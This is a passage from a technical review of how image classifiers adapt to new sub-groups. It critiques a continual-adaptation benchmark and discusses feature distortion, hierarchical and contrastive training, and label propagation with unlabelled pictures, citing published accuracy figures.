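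Ji and colleagues recognise the problem and write that a useful measure should rise when pictures under one label come to resemble earlier pictures under another. They propose measuring distances between the outputs of a network's intermediate layers. This would be more relevant to adaptation, since confusion arises when a bus has the features of a streetcar. But the scores would depend on the network. If it had never learned to separate buses from streetcars, the measured shift might be small when buses arrived.

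The paper also uses these scores in two incompatible ways. It attributes the good results on the sub-class sequence partly to the sequence having little shift, yet it groups sub-population shifts with shifts that require larger changes in the model. Both claims could be true under different measures of shift, but the experiments don't test this.

### Label-dependent and uniform rotation

The two rotation sequences allow a closer comparison of a label-dependent shift with a global one. In both, the angle grows by 30 degrees at each step until it reaches 90. The table gives results only for ResNet-18, with the same numbers of images at each step.

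| Sequence | Last step's data alone | All steps pooled | Full fine-tuning | One-layer side modules | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rotation | 56% | 59% | 58% | 62% | 74% |
| Label-dependent rotation | 57% | 63% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Red tint | 55% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Label reversal at the end | 53% | 21% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Sub-classes replaced | 35% | 53% | 57% | 57% | 58% |

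Of the 16 methods, 15 scored higher on the label-dependent rotation than on the uniform version. The average difference over all 16 was about three points, and fine-tuning scored seven points higher. These are not 16 independent tests, because the methods share data and many share a starting model. The tables also appear to report only one training run for each setting, so a repeat could easily give a smaller gap.

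The direction of rotation might have revealed the labels. Even at 90 degrees, where the black corners no longer help, a network could rule out some labels by finding which side of the image the sky is on.

The training procedure may have removed this clue. Ji and colleagues randomly flipped training pictures horizontally to reduce overfitting, and flipping a picture that has been rotated clockwise produces a mirror image rotated counterclockwise. If they flipped the pictures after rotating them, every label had training pictures rotated both ways, and direction no longer identified the label. The uniform sequence would have had the same mixture, making the two sequences nearly the same task. The paper doesn't give the order of the two operations. The oracles scored 75% and 74%, so direction evidently didn't help much, even for a network with plenty of data.

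There is also some doubt about how the experiments are labelled. The text and results table describe the sequences of varying length simply as rotations, but one figure caption calls the longest "conditional", the paper's word for label-dependent. The text is probably right. If the caption is right and applies to all the lengths, the first two rows of the table are two runs of the same experiment, and the seven-point gap between them reflects only chance and differences in tuning.

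After fine-tuning, ResNet-18 was one point short of the oracle on the sub-class sequence and 16 points short on uniform rotation, the most regular of global shifts. By this measure, rotation was much harder to adapt to than the replacement of sub-classes. This fits the earlier point that an ordinary convolutional network may have to change many layers to handle a rotation.

The table does not justify a general ranking. The sub-class sequence has 20 labels instead of 10, and its oracle reaches only 58%, which leaves less room for a shortfall. Only a third of its final pictures belong to a sub-class introduced at the last step, while the last rotation affects every picture. A sequence that replaced all three sub-classes at the end would allow a fairer comparison with rotation.

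### Yearbook portraits

Ji and colleagues checked their conclusions on a real sequence of American yearbook photographs from the 1930s to 2013, which the networks had to classify as male or female. Hairstyles and the demographic mix changed over the decades, but so did backgrounds and lighting. The sequence therefore combines something like a sub-population shift with changes in how the photographs were taken, and nobody has labelled the sub-groups so that the two can be separated.

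On the compressed pixels, every earlier decade was further from the last period than any step of the sub-class sequence was from its end. The decades' within-label scores ranged from 1.13 for the 1990s to 1.77 for the 1950s. Training the output layer first and then the whole network averaged 93%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning.

That advantage comes mostly from one bad run, in which fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 51%, about chance level. Without that run, the averages are 93% and 92%. The failure is a reason for caution about small differences elsewhere in the benchmark, because a single run per setting can't show whether a low score reflects a weak method or bad luck.

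### The missing measurements

The benchmark does not report a result for training only the output layer on the sub-class sequence. The method that starts with the output layer then trains all the remaining layers, and the tables give only the final accuracy, so it is unclear whether new output weights would have been enough. The tables also omit the historical model's accuracy on the last step before any adaptation, so the size of the drop that fine-tuning had to reverse is unknown.

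Ji and colleagues thus did not test the claim that sub-population shifts need larger changes to the model. In the best available comparison in the benchmark, on the DenseNets and ResNets, full fine-tuning and side modules both did nearly as well as the oracle, as one would expect if a modest change were enough.

Several other analyses in the paper come close to measuring the change. In one, Ji and colleagues drew a straight line in weight space from the model before the last round of training to the model after it,

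w(s) = (1 − s) w_before + s w_after,

and plotted accuracy as s went from 0 to 1. For many methods the line was flat on both the sub-class and tint sequences. They took this as a sign that the historical model already worked well on the last step. But a flat line can be long or short, so it does not reveal how far the weights moved. For most methods on the ResNets, accuracy also dropped sharply near the start of the line and rose sharply near the end, with a plateau between, so a flat stretch there doesn't mean that the starting model was good. They suggest adding up the total change in the weights to find the width of the plateau, which would also have supplied a measure of the size of the repair, but they report no such figure.

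In another analysis, using a sequence of noise, label reversal and rotation, they tried to plot how one plain network's weights moved towards the oracle's. They found the result uninformative because networks trained from different random starting values can have very different weights and still behave alike. Comparing the layers' outputs instead did not clearly separate the methods either. Neither analysis covered the sub-class sequence.

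They came closest to limiting how much the model changed when they tested ResNet-18 after a label reversal. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.7%, and adding a penalty for moving away from the old weights lowered this only to 67.3%. However, a reversal is the shift for which the old features are most clearly sufficient, so the same test on new sub-classes would be more informative.

The benchmark's software could fill most of these gaps. According to the paper, users can choose which layers to train, either by hand or with the measures from surgical fine-tuning, and can build the sequences from ImageNet. One could train only the output layer, then each block separately, then the whole network, on the same 4,000 final pictures for every type of shift. Recording the accuracy on each sub-class and how far the weights moved would show whether adapting to trains requires changing more of the network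 than adapting to a red tint does. The same tests would be worth running on a pretrained network.

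## Meeting a new sub-group without any labels from it

The adaptation methods described so far mostly learn from labelled target pictures. When a city's first buses appear on the road, nobody has labelled any pictures of them. An engineer can still decide how much of a pretrained network to change while training it on labelled source pictures, and can perhaps collect unlabelled pictures of the buses. The usual reason for changing more layers is that labelled pictures of buses could help the network learn features for them. That reason doesn't apply here, and changing more layers using source pictures alone can damage features that would have worked on buses.

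### How training on the source distorts features

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that have good features from pretraining and then learn a task from labeled source pictures alone, through either linear probing or full fine-tuning.

Their analysis uses a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, in which B computes the features and v holds the output weights. If the loss is the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes B in proportion to

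v Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the source examples. Multiplying this matrix by a new input u gives the change in the features of u. If u is at right angles to every source input, all the products xᵢ · u are zero, and u keeps the features that pretraining gave it. The features of source inputs do change, and v adapts to the changed ones. The same v must then score the unchanged features of u. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

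Suppose pretraining has produced the single feature z = x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is 3x₁ + 3x₂, or 3z. In the source, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing on the source finds v = 3, which gives the correct output everywhere. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the weight on x₁ together until their product is 3, with v at about 1.59 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.88. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, so for the target input (0, 1) the network outputs about 1.59 instead of 3.

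This case resembles the earlier example based on Lee and colleagues' theorem, but here the first layer should stay as it is, because the feature is already correct and there is no target example. In the earlier example, the first layer had to change because the network had no feature for the new direction, and a labelled target example could supply one.

Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning from a random or zero output layer leaves some error outside the source directions at every moment of training, provided that the pretrained features are accurate enough. Stopping early therefore doesn't solve the problem. The guaranteed error grows with

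φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|,

where v₀ is the starting output weights and v* the ideal ones. This suggests starting from output weights that are already close to v*, which linear probing can provide. In the example, v = 3 fits the source perfectly, so every gradient is zero and a second stage of full fine-tuning changes nothing. Engineers had sometimes used linear probing followed by full fine-tuning as a rule of thumb. Kumar and colleagues gave a reason to expect it to help on new distributions.

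### Linear probing and full fine-tuning on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on ten shifts, using target pictures only for testing. For two of the shifts, the sub-group swaps Living-17 and Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. The averages in the last row cover six source datasets and ten targets.

| Test pictures | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
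|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, source | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Living-17, target | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, source | 93.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| Entity-30, target | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Average, source / target | 85.1% / 59.3% | 82.9% / 66.2% | 85.7% / 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new collections that closely match the original datasets, so fitting the source data better also helped on the target.

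The average advantage of seven points comes mostly from three shifts with gaps of 18 to 24 points, not from the sub-group swaps, where the gaps were 4.4 and 2.5 points. The largest gap came when networks trained on sketches had to label photographs, clip art and paintings.

The two-stage method is also less useful on swaps than on average. Its difference from linear probing is within the margin of error on both targets. With CLIP features, it scored slightly lower than linear probing on the Living-17 target, at 77.0% against 78.6% for a ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for a vision transformer. Full fine-tuning scored 67.3% and 81.5%, respectively. For these swaps, the second stage mainly improves accuracy on the source.

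Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Kumar and colleagues normally set the penalty on large output weights by accuracy on held-out source images. When they set it by target accuracy instead, the accuracy of linear probing on Entity-30 rose from 63.2% to 69.2%. That six-point gain is more than twice the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning, but an engineer without target labels can't tune this way.

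They also measured how far each picture's features moved during training, which few of the studies discussed here did. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of target pictures by 0.0167. The target features moved less, as predicted, but in the idealised theory they would not move at all. The features of polar bears and sloth bears evidently share many directions, so the theory describes this swap only loosely. The two-stage method moved both sets of features 17 to 19 times less than full fine-tuning and was about five points more accurate on the target.

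Milder ways of restraining the change produced intermediate results on the Living-17 target. Training the output layer ten times faster than the rest gave 80.4%, penalising movement away from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%, and freezing the network while training a second one beside it gave 81.0%.

These results depend on good pretrained features. With weaker features from an earlier version of the same pretraining method, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the Living-17 target and linear probing scored 66%. The pretraining images also included the target sub-classes, without labels, so the layers below the output layer had already been trained on images of polar bears. If a sub-group is missing from the pretraining data as well, the features for it may be poor, in which case freezing them would be a mistake.

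### Training that prepares for unseen sub-groups

Another approach is to train on the source data so that the features are more useful for sub-groups nobody has collected yet. The robustness methods that Santurkar and colleagues tested on BREEDS gained a few percentage points at most. Rebalancing the source data did not help with missing sub-groups in SubpopBench, the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

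Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, trained a network on the broader categories that contain each label as well as on the label itself. The network learns to classify a picture as a mammal, then a carnivore, then a dog, with a separate output layer for each level. The layer for the broadest level sits lower in the network than the others. A picture counts towards the loss at one level only if the network has labelled it correctly at every broader level. They reasoned that a network that has learned what carnivores have in common should depend less on the particular breeds in the source.

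On Living-17, this raised a ResNet-18's target accuracy from 57.0% to 60.5%. An older method that sums the losses from all levels of the same hierarchy reached 58.8%, so about half the gain needed only the extra labels. On Non-living-26, target accuracy rose from 42.1% to 42.9%, and source accuracy fell by almost a point. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that in a deep hierarchy too few pictures pass all the earlier levels to train the last output layer well.

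They also wanted mistakes to be less serious, such as confusing a dog with a wolf rather than a snake. They measured this by the average number of steps in the hierarchy between the predicted and correct labels, counting a correct prediction as zero. This average fell by 11% on Living-17, but the number of mistakes also fell by 8%, so the average mistake was only about 3% closer to the correct label.

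Mukherjee and colleagues trained on one set of sub-classes from their own small dataset and tested on another, then swapped the sets. The ordinary network scored 49.5% in one direction and 55.5% in the other. That six-point difference is larger than the gain from their method in either direction, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single split.

Ordinary training tends to bunch together the features of all pictures with the same label, and the hierarchy does not address this. *Contrastive learning* works against this tendency without needing sub-group labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, such as different crops, and trains the network to give the copies similar features that differ from those of other pictures.

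The two aims conflict if a network simply pursues both, because one draws together the pictures under a label and the other pushes them apart. Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, separated them geometrically. Let x̂ be a picture's features and ŵ the output weights for its label, both scaled to length one. The contrastive loss uses only

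a = (x̂ − ŵ) / ‖x̂ − ŵ‖,

the direction from the label's weights to the picture. Pictures can then spread out around ŵ without moving away from it. On Living-17, this step raised accuracy at naming sub-classes from 36.1% to 45.1%, after training on broad labels alone and with one labelled example of each sub-class at test time.

That test used sub-classes whose pictures had appeared in training under their broad labels. Bukchin and colleagues also tested sub-classes that were absent from training. Compared with ordinary training of an equally large network, their method raised accuracy from 43.1% to 47.5% on an easier split of Living-17 and from 36.7% to 40.7% on a harder one, so its features separated the new kinds of animal better. But the test again supplied one labelled picture of each sub-class, and the task was to name the sub-class rather than the broad label. Features that separate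 buses from streetcars don't determine which of the two shares a broad label with bicycles.

Extending training from 200 to 800 passes through the data lowered accuracy on the sub-classes seen in training from 33.8% to 29.1% for a network trained only on broad labels. With the contrastive method, accuracy on those sub-classes rose from 45.1% to 58.2%. An engineer who trains only on broad labels until the loss stops falling may be discarding distinctions needed to recognize a new sub-group.

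Knowledge about what belongs together can also come from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million responses in which someone saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They left a pretrained network as it was and learned a linear transformation of its features, z′ = Wz + b. If S_ab is the similarity of pictures a and b after the transformation, the model's probability that a and b are the matching pair, which leaves c as the odd one out, is

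exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

Training W only to raise the probability of the choices people made scrambled the finer structure of the features. Only 12% of ImageNet test pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and average accuracy on tasks with five labelled examples per class fell from 67.7% to 47.6% for one CLIP network. Adding a second loss term that penalises changes in which pictures are close together preserved 76% of the nearest neighbours and raised the accuracy to 69.9%.

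On the CIFAR-100 split with three source and two target sub-classes, the combined method raised the same CLIP network's score in the earlier anomaly detection task from 73.7% to 87.1%. Its score without a shift also rose, from 88.5% to 95.8%, so the drop due to the new sub-classes shrank from 15 points to 9. The method made little difference on Living-17, where scores were already about 97%, and it did not improve anomaly detection with networks trained on ImageNet labels.

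A linear transformation adds no information to the features. An output layer with weights w on the transformed features gives the score w · (Wz + b), and an output layer on the original features gives the same score with weights Wᵀw and a suitable constant. The improvement must therefore come from how the features are arranged, which matters when a method compares distances or has few examples. For this CLIP network, W has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, and the same W is used for every label. If pretraining was broad enough, some new sub-groups apparently need only a modest rearrangement of features.

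For ordinary classification of unseen sub-groups, the gains from these training methods are small compared with those from more varied source data. In Su and colleagues' 2026 experiment, target accuracy rose by 18 points when the same number of training pictures came from three sub-classes per label instead of one. Including a few more kinds of vehicle in the training pictures could well improve accuracy more than any change to the loss.

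### Spreading labels through unlabelled pictures

Once buses are on the road, unlabelled pictures of them are easy to collect. In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) worked out when such pictures are enough to adapt a classifier. They start with a *teacher*, a classifier trained on the source, and look for a new classifier that agrees with the teacher on source pictures as far as possible. The new classifier must also be consistent, meaning that slight changes to a picture rarely change its prediction.

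Consistency can extend a label from one picture to another. Two pictures are neighbours if they share an altered version, and a consistent classifier gives neighbours the same label. If a chain of neighbours links a labelled motorcycle to an unlabelled three-wheeler and then to a small van, and the classifier labels the motorcycle "vehicles 1", it will give the other two that label as well.

The theory pairs each source sub-group with a target sub-group that has the same label. Its main assumption, *expansion*, requires the two to form one well-connected cloud of pictures. If one takes any part of the cloud that makes up at most half of it and adds all the neighbours, the result must be at least c times as large, for some c above 1, or fill the whole cloud. The error of the new classifier on the target is then at most

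max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ.

Here μ is the largest share of pictures on which the classifier may be inconsistent, and the correct classifier must also meet this limit. The largest ratio of a target sub-group's share of the data to its source partner's share is r. The margin γ measures how much more often the teacher gives the correct label than the most common wrong one. If it labels 70% of bicycles correctly and gives the most common wrong label to 20%, its margin on bicycles is 0.5. The teacher can be wrong on every target picture.

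With c = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the formula guarantees an error below 4.8%. If the cloud is barely connected, with c = 1.1, the guarantee weakens to 33.6%. The guarantee also becomes useless if the correct classifier is inconsistent on even a few per cent of pictures, so the formula is more useful for understanding which conditions help than for predicting accuracy.

Importance weighting failed on new sub-groups because the source share of buses was zero, which left the ratio undefined. Pairing avoids this by comparing buses with a sub-group that the source does contain, such as motorcycles, so the ratio is finite. The paired sub-groups need to be near each other, but they don't need to overlap. However, the theory assumes that such pairs exist, which is doubtful for buses. Small alterations will not connect a motorcycle to a bus, while a bus may have many neighbours among the streetcars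 of "vehicles 2". Consistency training would then give buses the wrong label, and more unlabelled pictures would only increase the network's confidence in that label.

Cai and colleagues offer two ways to bring distant sub-groups closer. One is to measure how close images are by their features instead of their pixels. The other is to add a third set of unlabelled images that fills the gap between source and target. This set could contain vans and minibuses, for instance, even if neither is common in the source or target.

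They tested the feature-based approach on Entity-30, starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled pictures by a method that groups similar ones together. To make the network's predictions consistent, they used FixMatch, which trains it to predict for a heavily altered picture what it predicted for a mildly altered version. The two rival methods in the table instead try to make the overall distribution of features similar for source and target pictures.

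| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| Matching feature distributions (DANN) | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| Matching feature distributions (MDD) | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| Consistency (FixMatch) | 90.9% | 72.6% |

A gain of 16 points without target labels is far more than any robustness method achieved on BREEDS. The resulting accuracy approaches the 77.6% that Santurkar and colleagues reached on the same task by retraining a ResNet-50's output layer with plentiful target labels, although their network had no pretraining. But when source and target differed mainly in visual style, adding FixMatch to MDD raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points on one dataset and 1.6 on another.

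The ranking makes sense for a swap, because matching whole distributions does not specify which source sub-group a new one should join. It can align buses with streetcars as easily as with motorcycles. Consistency relies on resemblance between individual pictures, which is usually a good guide in Entity-30, where the new carnivores are dogs and the source already has three breeds.

The test was favourable in other ways. The pretraining pictures came from ImageNet and so included the target sub-classes. Cai and colleagues also used an adjustment that pushes the mix of predicted labels on unlabelled pictures towards the mix in the labelled data. The adjustment is correct for BREEDS, where every label is equally common in source and target. If a city bought so many buses that "vehicles 1" became more common, the same adjustment would push the predictions for some bus pictures towards other labels.

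More recent work applies unlabelled data to much larger pretrained models. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports gains on wildlife photographs, which support changing the features before fitting the output layer when the pretrained features are poor. However, that test was not a clean swap of sub-groups.
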